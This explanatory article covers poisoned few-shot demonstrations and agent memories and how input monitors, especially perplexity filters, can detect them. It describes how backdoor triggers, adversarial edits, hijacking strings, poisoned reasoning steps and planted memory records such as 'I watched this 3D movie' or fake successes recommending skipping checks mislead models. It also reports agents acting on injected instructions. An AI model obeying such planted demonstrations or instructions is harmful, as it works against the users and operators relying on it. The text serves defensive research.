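# Detecting Poisoned Demonstration Examples by Monitoring a Model's Inputs

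## Few-shot prompts and input monitors

A large language model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. This is called in-context learning, and each example, an input paired with its output, is called a demonstration. In-context learning makes models easy to adapt because they don't need retraining, but it also lets anyone who can change the demonstrations change what the model does. A poisoned demonstration is one that somebody has chosen, altered or planted to change the model's behaviour against the user's interest. Input monitoring tests the demonstrations themselves to try to catch poisoned ones before they take effect.

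Security researchers often use "poisoning" to mean an attack on a model's training or fine-tuning, the only kind that Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) count in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Those attacks change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and are hard to undo. A poisoned demonstration doesn't change the weights and works only while it is in a prompt, so a text filter might stop it.

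### A prompt with five demonstrations

Suppose a cinema website wants to sort reviews into positive and negative. Its prompt might look like this:

```
Review: A warm, funny film with a terrific lead.   Sentiment: positive
Review: Two hours I will never get back.           Sentiment: negative
Review: The ending had our whole row in tears.     Sentiment: positive
Review: Flat jokes and a plot full of holes.       Sentiment: negative
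Review: I went back the next day to see it again.  Sentiment: positive
Review: Clever for ten minutes, then just loud.    Sentiment:
```

The last line is the query, the case the website needs answered. The prompt doesn't describe the task, so the model has to infer from the five examples that it should respond with one of two words, whichever matches the reviewer's opinion.

Write S for the five demonstrations, (x₁, y₁) to (x₅, y₅), x for the query, and Y for the set of possible outputs, here "positive" and "negative". The model assigns each candidate y a probability given everything in the prompt, and its prediction is the candidate with the highest one:

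ŷ = argmax P(y | S, x), over all y in Y

If the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.92 and "positive" 0.08, the answer is "negative". Dong, Li and colleagues (2023) use essentially this definition in *A Survey on In-context Learning* and stress that no parameters change. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) adopt one account of what happens inside the model, in which it infers a hidden variable from the demonstrations S, roughly which task this is, and uses it to answer the query x. An attacker who edits S is trying to shift that inference.

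The survey compared three automatic methods of choosing demonstrations on SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences. GPT-2, released in 2019, scored between 51.0 and 86.7 depending on the method, while Llama 3 scored between 88.9 and 90.3. A better model can therefore be far less sensitive to the choice of clean examples, at least on an easy task. But *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) found that a single demonstration with a corrupted rule substantially reduced performance on tasks where the model must infer the rule from the demonstrations. Sentiment classification is probably less vulnerable, since a model can already recognize a negative review without examples.

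### Where demonstrations come from, and who can alter them

Demonstrations remain in use even as models have improved. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, describes examples as among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends always including them. A separate guide from Google Cloud, however, lists examples as optional and notes that Gemini models often do well on straightforward tasks without any prompt engineering.

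The simplest source of demonstrations is a person who types them into a prompt. Developers and anyone else with write access to the code or the deployment can alter them. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, assume an attacker who controls the whole deployment while users can only submit queries. This is a strong assumption, and an insider with such access could do plenty of damage without altering the demonstrations.

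Shared templates let more people influence the examples in a prompt. A template is a ready-made prompt, often with its examples filled in, that one team writes and others copy. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building applications on language models, lets customers publish a set of examples to anyone who has the link, according to LangChain's documentation. Outsiders with the link can view the examples but not change them. The risk is that whoever wrote the set, or broke into the author's account, decides what every copy contains, and the people who paste it in may never read it closely.

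Many systems no longer use a fixed list of examples. In what LangChain calls dynamic few-shot prompting, the software keeps a large pool of examples and retrieves the ones most similar to each query. LangChain's *Few-shot prompting* lists four origins for the pool: people, a stronger model, user feedback, and a model's assessment of its own work. One example it gives is a pool of all interactions that received positive feedback. An ordinary user can write a candidate example for such a pool and then give it positive feedback. The attacker in the study by He and colleagues fits this setting better than an insider does, because this attacker controls part of the pool for one task but does not know which model will read it, how many examples each prompt holds or what the template looks like.

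The newest source is agent memory. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in steps, usually with tools, and many agents store past cases. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which each record pairs an earlier query q with the reasoning steps R that the agent produced for it. For a new query, the agent fetches the k most similar records and builds the prompt (q₁, R₁), …, (q_k, R_k), q, which has the same form as the sentiment prompt but with reasoning steps in place of labels.

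Such memories help agents a good deal, so owners will be reluctant to switch the memories off. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, report that Qwen 2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, completed 83.6% of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent navigates by text, when given retrieved records of past runs. It completed 29.9% without examples. Their store held scripted expert runs and was read-only, so only its builder could have poisoned it.

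Other stores keep growing while the agent works, so their exposure to poisoning depends on how the system chooses which cases to keep. The agent in *Evolving Medical Imaging Agents via Experience-driven Self-skill Discovery* (2026) checks its training predictions against known answers and saves steps only from the correct ones. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) describes ReasoningBank, a memory system in which a language model estimates whether each attempt succeeded, and the system draws lessons from both successes and failures. The agents that Dong, Xu and colleagues attack rely on user feedback and share one memory among all users. With only ordinary queries, any user can plant a record that the agent later shows to someone else.

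Outsiders are already trying to write to the memories of commercial assistants. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding text in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a visitor clicks the button, the text tries to make their assistant remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and the motive was ordinary marketing. The companies planted instructions rather than demonstrations, but both methods target the assistant's memory.

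### Scores, thresholds and how to grade a monitor

An input monitor uses a score and a threshold to decide which demonstrations to flag. The score s(d) assigns each demonstration d a number, higher for more suspicious, and the monitor flags d if s(d) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. The score is based on some definition of abnormal, such as having improbable wording or a wrong label. The right threshold depends on how many false alarms and missed poisoned demonstrations the operator can tolerate.

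Take ten demonstrations, four of them poisoned, with invented scores:

| Demonstration | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | poisoned | 0.92 |
| B | clean | 0.81 |
| C | poisoned | 0.77 |
| D | poisoned | 0.64 |
| E | clean | 0.58 |
| F | clean | 0.45 |
| G | clean | 0.40 |
| H | poisoned | 0.33 |
| I | clean | 0.21 |
| J | clean | 0.12 |

With the threshold at 0.6, the monitor flags A, B, C and D. It catches three of the four poisoned examples, a detection rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the six clean ones, a false-alarm rate of about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 also catches H, the fourth poisoned example, but B, E, F and G are now false alarms, which raises the false-alarm rate to 67%. At 0.9, the monitor flags only A, so there are no false alarms but the detection rate falls to 25%.

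AUROC evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Four poisoned and six clean examples make 24 pairs. A scores higher than all six clean examples, C and D score higher than five each, and H scores higher than two. The poisoned example therefore scores higher in 18 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

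*When Context Bites* (2026) tested whether language models with no special training could spot poisoned context on three question-answering benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than chance, while Qwen2.5-7B scored between 0.79 and 0.85. The poison was in retrieved documents, so these figures may not hold for demonstrations.

A single AUROC can flatter a monitor. The toy score gets 0.75, yet no threshold catches more than one poisoned example without also flagging a clean one, because B scores so high. An operator who tolerates very few false alarms cares about that corner of the range and not about the average. (Four poisoned examples in ten is also far more than most real stores would hold, and rarity changes what an alarm is worth.)

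False alarms also add up across a prompt. If a monitor wrongly flags one clean example in six, and its errors are independent, about 60% of clean five-example prompts will lose at least one demonstration. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured this effect in an agent whose memory contained nothing hostile. A filter that checked ten retrieved memories for each question dropped 2.2% of the memories, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory.

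### Unusual examples and hostile examples

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that differ from a reference set of normal ones, while adversarial-input detection flags inputs that somebody built to mislead the model, whether or not they look unusual. An out-of-distribution detector can catch some attacks because they contain strange text, but it can also fail, as two examples show.

If a reviewer in Glasgow writes "Pure dead brilliant, so it wis. Ah wis greetin by the end" and somebody labels it positive, the label is right ("greetin" means crying) and the example is harmless. But an out-of-distribution detector will give it a high score if the reference set contains only standard English reviews. The flag is correct in the sense that the example is out of distribution, and it becomes a false alarm only when the operator treats it as evidence of an attack. Adding Scots reviews to the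 reference set would lower the example's score.

An attacker could add the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" to a correctly labelled negative review. Zhao and colleagues used this sentence as a trigger, a phrase that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when it appears in a query. The sentence is grammatical and on topic, and many honest reviewers could have written it, so an out-of-distribution detector is unlikely to rank the example above those around it and will almost certainly rank it below the review from Glasgow. To catch it, a monitor needs other evidence, such as what the sentence appears alongside, how it affects the model's answers, or who added it.

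Adversarial-input detection also covers attacks that do not involve demonstrations. In *ICL-Evader*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) leave S unchanged and alter the query x, for instance by adding a claim that the text is benign, so that a toxicity filter lets it through. Catching altered queries does not show that a monitor can catch altered examples, because the alterations are hidden in different text and serve a different purpose.

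### Four places to put a monitor

A monitor can run when a system stores an example, when the system retrieves it, when the software assembles the prompt, or while the model processes the prompt. What the monitor can detect depends on the stage at which it runs.

The best time to check where an example came from is when it is stored. Bhowmik points out that a filter at this stage has access to the whole conversational turn and its speaker, and needs to check each item only once. For a hand-written prompt, the equivalent is a review whenever somebody edits the file. LangChain's example sets make such a review easier, because every addition, change or deletion creates a new version that a monitor could compare with the last. At this stage, however, there is no way to tell which query will retrieve the example or which other examples will appear beside it. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in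 *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, describe an agent that summarises a manipulated web page into its memory, then retrieves the entry weeks later in another session and acts on it. A check confined to one turn would cover either the storage or the retrieval, but not both.

At retrieval, a monitor can compare the query with the example and measure how closely they match. If it keeps a log, it can also detect an example that is repeatedly retrieved for one particular kind of question. However, the example's origin may no longer be available by then. The retrieval filter in Bhowmik's study received only a short extracted string, without the source turn or the question. Withholding the question was a design choice, and another system could include it, but the source is harder to recover unless the store recorded it. *MIND* (2026), a defence for agent memory, assumes that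 a defender can only guard what enters the store and filter what is retrieved from it.

Once the software has assembled the prompt, a monitor can read all of S in order, along with the template and the query, and compare the examples with each other. It can then detect that the same sentence about a 3D film appears in every second negative review and in no positive one, a pattern that suggests deliberate poisoning but that no single review would reveal. Monitoring at this stage also covers all four sources, since even a hand-typed demonstration has to pass through the prompt. However, some agents edit the examples they retrieve. The system in *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) fetches past experiences as candidate demonstrations and then rewrites several of them into one piece of guidance for the task. A monitor that scores or removes individual examples has to run before this rewrite, because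 afterward the examples are no longer separate.

While a model processes a prompt, a monitor can check the model's activations (the internal vectors it computes) and attention (the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt influences the rest) as well as the text. A business that rents a model through a provider's interface usually lacks access to this internal data. The signal can appear before the model becomes confident in an answer. Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of models given a corrupted demonstration and found both the correct and the incorrect rule in the middle layers, while confidence in an answer formed only in the late ones. They were studying how models fail and did not build a detector. *When Context Bites* presents a detector for retrieved documents that tracks a collapse in the model's attention across them. It beat both the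 specialised detectors and the general-purpose models in the comparison.

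## What makes a demonstration poisoned

Whether a demonstration is poisoned depends on who put it in the prompt and whether they meant to work against the person or business that relies on the model's answers. Neither fact is in the text of the demonstration.

Suppose the cinema website's prompt contains the review "Flat jokes and a plot full of holes" with the label "positive". If an annotator clicked the wrong button, the example has a noisy label. If somebody changed the label so that bad reviews would pass as good ones, the example is poisoned. The text is the same in both cases, so a monitor that reads only the text must give both the same score. The website would want to remove the example either way, but if it was poisoned, the attacker may have planted others and will probably try again.

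### Correct examples that make answers worse

An example can have the right label and still do damage. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, separate correctness from usefulness. A demonstration (xᵢ, yᵢ) is correct if yᵢ = g(xᵢ), where g is the rule that gives the right output for any input. Its usefulness depends on the rest of the prompt and on the queries:

U(i) = R(D without i) − R(D)

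Here D is the full set of demonstrations and R is the model's expected error rate. If the model gets 10% of queries wrong with all five demonstrations and 7% wrong without the fourth, the fourth demonstration's usefulness is −3 percentage points, so the website would do better to drop it.

To test this, Qiu and colleagues edited film reviews to reverse their sentiment, then changed the labels to match. For example, "I can't say this film is wonderful" is correctly labelled negative. They replaced between a quarter and all of the 32 demonstrations in a prompt with such reviews and repeated each test with 100 random selections. They tested models from Llama 2 to the recent Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. Accuracy fell across model families and sizes, sometimes below the model's score with no demonstrations, and it fell more in smaller models. They suggest that when many examples contain a negation that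 flips the meaning, the model may treat flipping as part of the task and apply it to ordinary reviews.

Nobody was attacking these prompts, so the examples were unhelpful rather than poisoned. Negative usefulness is a good reason to remove an example, but it is weak evidence that anyone planted it.

### Orders, and examples the user wants

A prompt injection is text that gives the model orders, such as a line in an email telling an assistant to forward all future invoices to a new address. A poisoned demonstration shows the model a case whose pattern it copies, without giving any order. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between attacks that carry explicit markers, such as "remember" or "from now on", and attacks that look like ordinary content. The paper puts a made-up record of a past success in the second group, and a filter that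 searches for commands would not detect such a record.

Harmful examples can also come from the user. Someone who wants dangerous instructions might fill a prompt with examples of an assistant answering dangerous questions, hoping the model will do the same. This is a jailbreak, an attempt to get past a model's safeguards. It may harm other people, but it doesn't work against the user, so the examples are not poisoned in the sense used here.

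The same technique can be used to harm whoever deploys a model or to help a user get past its refusals. In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) added short strings of text to demonstrations in two sets of experiments. In one, the strings made a model call every film review positive, which would harm a website that wanted honest labels. In the other, they made a model stop refusing harmful requests, as the person making those requests would want. A detector could do well on the jailbreak version by recognizing questions about weapons or hacking, so its success there would reveal little about how it handles film reviews.

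### An attacker who only selects

Suppose the cinema website has several thousand honest, correctly labelled reviews, and an attacker chooses which five go into the prompt. The attacker picks negative reviews that mention 3D and positive reviews that don't. The prompt now links 3D with a negative label, much as Zhao and colleagues did by inserting their trigger sentence, but the attacker hasn't changed any review or label.

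These demonstrations are poisoned under the definition because somebody chose them to mislead the model. It is more accurate to call the set poisoned than any single review, since each review would be harmless in another prompt. The harm to the website is the same either way, and a monitor that scores examples one at a time cannot detect the poisoning.

It is less clear how much damage an attacker could do by only selecting examples. Zhou and colleagues note that the choice and order of examples can move a model's results from random guessing to nearly the best known. However, the choice of film reviews affected Llama 3 far less than GPT-2, so an attacker may be able to do little harm on an easy task with a good model. Finding a harmful set may not take much computation. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025) presents a search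 for helpful sets that needed 87% fewer model calls than earlier methods, and an attacker could try to adapt it to find harmful ones. Qiu and colleagues come closest to testing the danger, since all their examples are correct, but they edited the inputs and were not studying attacks.

Evidence of hostile selection comes from comparing the prompt with the pool. If 2% of the negative reviews in the pool mention 3D, two negative reviews picked at random would both mention it in about one prompt in 2,500. But a system that retrieves examples similar to the query will fetch reviews of 3D films whenever the query is about one. The monitor therefore has to account for how the system is supposed to select examples before it flags a selection as suspicious.

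### Wrong labels

Researchers tested most of the direct attacks on few-shot prompts in 2023 and 2024. Their results show what each manipulation can do, but not how well a model from late 2026 would resist it.

The simplest manipulation changes only the output of a demonstration. He et al. replaced each label with one drawn at random from the possible labels. On SST-2, a collection of film reviews, this cut Llama2-7B's accuracy from 88.6% to 82.1%. The drop is small partly because SST-2 has only two labels, so about half of the random labels are still correct. On a set of Twitter messages with four emotion labels, where about three in four random labels would be wrong, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 43.6%. GPT-4 lost only about three points on each task.

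Random labels are a mild version of this attack. An attacker might do more harm by flipping every label, or only the labels of reviews about one studio. Each version leaves labels that contradict their text, which are easy to spot in film reviews but much harder in tasks that need expert knowledge.

### Small edits to the text

Other attacks keep the label and change a few words or letters of the input. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, used misspellings and word swaps to mislead LLaMA-7B in sorting encyclopedia entries by topic. The attack turned 59.4% of correct answers into wrong ones with one demonstration in the prompt and 97.7% with eight, since each extra demonstration gave the attacker more text to alter. The researchers tailored these edits to each query, which a real attacker usually can't do. A version meant to work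 on unseen queries reached 72.3%.

He and colleagues dropped the need to know the query. Their attack, ICLPoison, looks for edits that most disturb the model's hidden states, the activations that represent the task it has inferred from the examples. They allowed at most five changes per example. These are the accuracies on SST-2:

| Demonstrations | Llama2-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.6% | 95.1% |
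| Random labels | 82.1% | 92.5% |
| Words swapped for synonyms | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| Characters changed | 26.8% | 86.1% |
| Tokens added at the end | 20.4% | 82.3% |

Llama2-7B scored 18.5%, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so it was either reversing the labels or producing text that wasn't a label. We can't tell which from the accuracy alone. The website would probably notice either problem quickly. GPT-4 did much better, but He and colleagues had no access to its hidden states and attacked it with examples designed for Llama2-7B. An attack designed for GPT-4 might have lowered its accuracy more.

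The figures in the table are also for an attacker who has altered every example in the pool. When He and colleagues altered only 10% of the pool, Llama2-7B lost a little over 7 points on SST-2, and at 20% it lost 15. If each prompt uses five examples drawn at random, about 41% of prompts would contain at least one altered example at the 10% rate, and 67% at the 20% rate. The affected prompts would therefore have lost roughly 17 to 22 points on average, and most of them would contain only one altered example.

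Such edits may leave odd wording, a misspelling or a shift in the model's activations. Synonym swaps are the hardest of the three to spot by eye and raised perplexity the least. Some swaps may also have made labels wrong. He and colleagues found synonyms with GloVe, which places words near each other if they appear in similar contexts. Words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", often do. If an edit replaces one with the other, the review no longer matches its label, and a label check might catch it.

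Greedy gradient-guided injection (GGI), an attack by Zhou and colleagues, adds strings to demonstrations to push the model towards one chosen answer whatever the query. It assumes the attacker publishes the model and so has full access to it. A later version of the paper tests LLaMA3.1-8b, released in 2024. With eight altered demonstrations, the model's accuracy on negative SST-2 reviews fell from 81.0% to zero because it called every review positive. With two, accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 73.4%. The strings are made of real words that don't belong where they appear, such as a stray "For" at the end of a review. A monitor could look for these misplaced words, or for demonstrations that push every answer the same way.

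### A trigger with correct labels

A backdoor is harder to notice than an attack that makes every answer "positive", because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The sentence about a 3D film is a trigger from ICLAttack. Zhao and colleagues added it to some of the negative examples and left every label correct. When the same sentence appeared in a positive review, the model usually called the review negative.

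Across three datasets, the average attack success rate was 95.0% on OPT, a family of models Meta released in 2022. On the film reviews in SST-2, the 13-billion-parameter version classified 93.2% of positive reviews containing the trigger as negative. Its accuracy on reviews without the trigger was 93.5%, slightly above the 92.0% with clean demonstrations, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. The success rates probably include some mistakes the models would have made anyway, because Zhao and colleagues give no comparison rate for clean demonstrations. Such mistakes can explain little of the success rate on film reviews, which OPT rarely got wrong, but they could explain more on the offensive-language dataset, where clean accuracy was below 77%.

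In a second version of the attack, the trigger is the template. The attacker changes the wording around some negative examples, such as the phrase that introduces the label, and puts the same altered wording around the query. The reviews and the user's question are unchanged. A monitor that checks only the reviews would miss this, but one that checks the assembled prompt could detect that the examples follow two different templates.

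With only five demonstrations in a prompt, a monitor has few chances to see that the inserted sentence always comes with the same label.

### An added reasoning step

For harder tasks, demonstrations often include the reasoning that leads to the answer. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) poisoned this reasoning. A clean demonstration has a question, several reasoning steps and a correct answer. A poisoned one also has a trigger in the question and an extra step after the genuine ones, and its answer is the result of that extra step. In the arithmetic tasks, the extra step multiplied the result by 2.1, so an answer of 24 would become 50.4. When a query contained the trigger, the model repeated the extra step.

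The attack's average success rate across six benchmarks was 76.6% for Llama 2, 85.1% for GPT-3.5, 87.1% for PaLM 2 and 97.0% for GPT-4. An earlier kind of trigger attack, which lacked the extra step, never exceeded 18.3% on these tasks. Changing an example's answer from 24 to 50.4 seems to work poorly unless the example also shows the step that produces the new answer. GPT-4 was the best reasoner of the four and the easiest to mislead, but four models from around 2023 are too few to predict how current ones would behave.

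The final answer in each of BadChain's poisoned examples is wrong, so unlike ICLAttack, it is not clean-label poisoning. A monitor could solve the problem again and compare answers, or look for a step that has no basis in the question. As with ICLAttack, the attacker has to get the trigger into the query as well as alter the demonstrations. Xiang and colleagues imagine this being done by a dishonest prompt-writing service, or by someone who intercepts the query on its way to the model. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) notes that BadChain and two later attacks on reasoning, one of them aimed at code generation, all require the attacker to interfere while the model is in use.

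### Planted successes in agent memory

An attacker who can write to an agent's memory can plant a whole case instead of editing one, but getting the agent to retrieve it is difficult. For an attack called AgentPoison, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) designed a trigger that makes queries resemble the planted cases and little else in memory. The agent then retrieves those cases when a query contains the trigger, and rarely otherwise.

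AgentPoison planted 20 records among about 23,000 in a driving agent, 4 among 10,000 passages in a question-answering agent, and 2 among about 700 in a health-records agent. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or Llama 3. On average, everything the agent retrieved was poisoned in 81% of tests, and the attacker got the intended final outcome, such as a collision, in 63%. Some of those outcomes may have been ordinary errors, since the question-answering agent with Llama 3 was right only about half the time without any attack. The planted records read naturally, but they have to sit close together in the space the system uses to measure similarity, and that cluster could reveal the attack.

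A planted case may not need a trigger. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), Srivastava and He planted ten made-up successes among 100 honest records in the memory of a GPT-4o data-analysis agent. Each planted record described a common task and recommended an unsafe shortcut, such as skipping a check and marking the work as validated. Over 12 ordinary queries, the agent retrieved 48 records, 23 of them planted. Random retrieval would have returned only four or five planted records. The experiment measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show how often the agent would have followed the bad advice. Srivastava and He also wrote both the records and the queries, so the two may have matched more closely than they would in practice.

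Dash and colleagues tested whether agents would store fabricated records of past successes and later act on them. They placed the records in documents, emails and other material read by two agents, both running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025. OpenClaw stored 32% of the records and later acted on 12% of those it stored. HERMES stored 73% and acted on 35% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall attack success rate of about 4% for OpenClaw and 26% for HERMES. HERMES loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw has to choose to search its memory.

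The agents stored direct commands to remember something less often than the fabricated successes, but were much more likely to act on them later. Overall, the commands worked about 37% of the time in this test, compared with about 8% for the fabricated successes. The way an example is told may also matter. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) found in pilot tests on security agents that false write-ups were often more convincing when told as a solver's own story than when stated as plain claims.

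Newer models still have this problem. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. They inserted one hostile instruction into a tool result, then gave the agent ordinary tasks in later sessions. The agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system. When they tuned the instruction to each system, the range rose to 30.1% to 71.0%. When they used more varied tasks and first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the range was 0% to 45.2%, partly because the hostile entry had to compete with many others for retrieval.

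The attack in *MemoryDojo* starts as a prompt injection, so these figures are not success rates for planted demonstrations. But if the agent obeys the injected instruction, the memory system may save a record of that session, which then becomes an example of the agent doing what the attacker wanted. Yang and colleagues found that, with the untuned instruction, between 18% and 40% of the later sessions that retrieved poisoned material, depending on the system, drew at least partly on entries that the system had written or rewritten after the original attack. Such a record is especially hard for a monitor that checks origins to catch because, unlike a fabricated success, it describes something the agent really did.

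### Possible traces

The evidence that a manipulation leaves may be in the example, in the rest of the prompt or in the system's logs.

| Manipulation | What changes | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The output | A label that contradicts the text or the labels of similar examples |
| Word or character edits (ICLPoison) | A few words or letters of the input | Odd wording, misspellings, unusual activations |
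| Added strings (GGI) | A few tokens at the end of the input | Words that don't fit, a push towards one answer for every query |
| Trigger sentence with correct labels (ICLAttack) | One natural sentence in some inputs | A phrase that appears with only one label |
| Template as trigger (ICLAttack) | The wording around some examples | Two templates in one prompt |
| Added reasoning step (BadChain) | The question, one step and the answer | A step with no basis in the question, a wrong answer, a rare phrase |
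| Planted case with a trigger (AgentPoison) | A new record in memory | A tight cluster of records that the system retrieves only for certain queries |
| Planted success without a trigger (MemoryGraft) | A new record in memory | An unsafe shortcut, unusually frequent retrieval, no matching run in the logs |
| Record of an agent obeying an earlier injection (MemoryDojo) | A new record of a real session | An action that no user asked for, a link back to an outside source |
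| Selection of genuine examples | Nothing in any example | A set that differs from the pool in a way the selection rule can't explain |

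## Detecting improbable text

Misspellings, out-of-place words and stray tokens all make a demonstration less probable as English. A language model can measure this because it estimates how likely each next word is. A perplexity filter runs such a model over the demonstrations and flags any text whose estimated probability is too low. The filter requires no examples of past attacks or knowledge of the task. Researchers borrowed it from work on jailbreaks and on backdoors planted in training, and much of the evidence still comes from that work.

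### Perplexity

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives each token wᵢ a probability based on the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is small for an expected token and large for a surprising one. Perplexity averages these values over all n tokens of a text W and then undoes the logarithm:

PPL(W) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

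Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.02. The negative natural logarithms are 1.61, 3.00, 0.69 and 3.91. Their average is 2.30, so the perplexity is e^2.30, or 10. The perplexity would be the same if the model had given equal probability to ten possible tokens at each step.

Some papers report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average before exponentiation. Both measures rank texts in the same order, so a filter can use either, but their values differ greatly. For example, a log-perplexity of 5.48 is a perplexity of about 240.

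In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gave "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045. Reversing the meaning less than doubled the score, while a typo that didn't change the meaning made it almost eight times as high.

Wrong labels are hard to detect from the perplexity of a whole demonstration. Suppose a review and its label come to 12 tokens, and the model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. Replacing the right label with the wrong one raises the demonstration's log-perplexity by about 0.18, and clean film reviews differ from each other by far more.

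A defender can compute the score with a different model from the one that answers the query. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) notes that attackers usually compute perplexity with the model they are targeting, while defenders more often use one strong model for every text. A business that rents its main model can run a small open model just for the filter.

### Whole texts and windows

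The simplest filter computes one score for the whole prompt. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested this filter and another that splits the prompt into short windows and flags the prompt if any window scores too high.

Windows help because the ordinary tokens in a long prompt can dilute a short strange string's effect on the average score. Take a 200-token prompt in which 190 ordinary tokens have an average negative log-likelihood of 3 and 10 strange ones have an average of 8. The whole prompt scores 3.25, barely above normal, but a window that covers only the strange tokens scores 8. However, false alarms add up across windows, as they do across demonstrations. If each window had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of clean prompts with 20 windows would trigger the filter.

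Jain and colleagues tested two perplexity filters, one that scores the whole text and one that scores windows of ten tokens. The jailbreaks came from GCG, an automatic search for 20 tokens of gibberish to append to a harmful request. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the same kind of requests without gibberish. Across five models, at most 1% of the jailbreaks got past either filter. The whole-text filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on which model computed the scores. One likely reason for the false alarms is that the threshold was based on harmful requests, which are less varied than ordinary instructions.

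For few-shot prompts, the natural window is a single demonstration. The reviews in the cinema website's prompt have ten words or fewer, so a ten-token window would cover about one review. A stored agent run can be much longer and would need several windows.

The scores also depend on whether the monitor scores each demonstration alone or as part of the prompt. In a prompt, the earlier demonstrations make repeated text more predictable. If two reviews contain "I watched this 3D movie", the model will likely assign a high probability to "this 3D movie" when a third review begins "I watched". The trigger would then look less suspicious the more often the attacker used it. Scoring each demonstration alone avoids this problem.

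### What a threshold catches

He and colleagues measured log-perplexity for the demonstrations that their ICLPoison attack had altered. These are the results for SST-2 film reviews with Llama2-7B:

| Demonstrations | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| Clean | 5.48 ± 1.16 |
| Words swapped for synonyms | 6.66 ± 0.73 |
| Characters changed | 7.45 ± 0.70 |
| Tokens added at the end (suffix) | 7.75 ± 1.13 |

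Estimating how many of these a filter would catch requires assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution and that the ± figure is the standard deviation of individual examples' scores.

The paper calls the ± figure a standard error, which would measure the uncertainty of the average rather than the spread of individual scores. In that case, individual scores would vary by more than the ± figure, clean and poisoned scores would overlap more, and the detector would be weaker than estimated below. However, this seems unlikely if the average covers many examples. With 100 examples, a standard error of 1.16 would imply a standard deviation of 11.6 around an average of 5.48, for a score that cannot fall below zero.

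Under these assumptions, a threshold of 7.39 gives a false-alarm rate of 5% on clean reviews. It catches about 63% of the reviews with added tokens, 54% of those with changed characters and 16% of those with synonym swaps. Raising the threshold to 8.18 cuts the false-alarm rate to 1%, but the detection rates fall to 35%, 15% and 2%.

The AUROC for synonym swaps would be about 0.80, which sounds respectable, but the detector misses five out of six poisoned reviews at a 5% false-alarm rate. Synonym swaps move most scores from the low or middle part of the clean range to the upper part, but seldom above it.

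The same calculation for the other four collections in the study gives very different detection rates, again at 5% false alarms:

| Collection | Threshold | Synonyms | Characters | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.39 | 16% | 54% | 63% |
| Sentences from linguistics books | 6.40 | 12% | 86% | over 99% |
| Twitter messages | 6.70 | 9% | 77% | 79% |
| Lines of poetry | 6.79 | 23% | over 99% | 99% |
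| News | 3.04 | 60% | 94% | 97% |

Synonym swaps are the hardest to catch in every collection. They are easiest to catch in the news collection, where clean texts have the lowest scores and vary least. A perplexity filter works best when the clean examples resemble each other.

A monitor can also average the scores of all five demonstrations in a prompt. Random differences partly cancel out, so the spread falls from 1.16 for single clean scores to 0.52 for clean averages, and a threshold of 6.33 is enough to keep false alarms at 5% of prompts. If all five film reviews contain synonym swaps, the average exceeds this threshold about 84% of the time. If only one does, the detection rate is about 10%, because the four clean reviews dilute its score.

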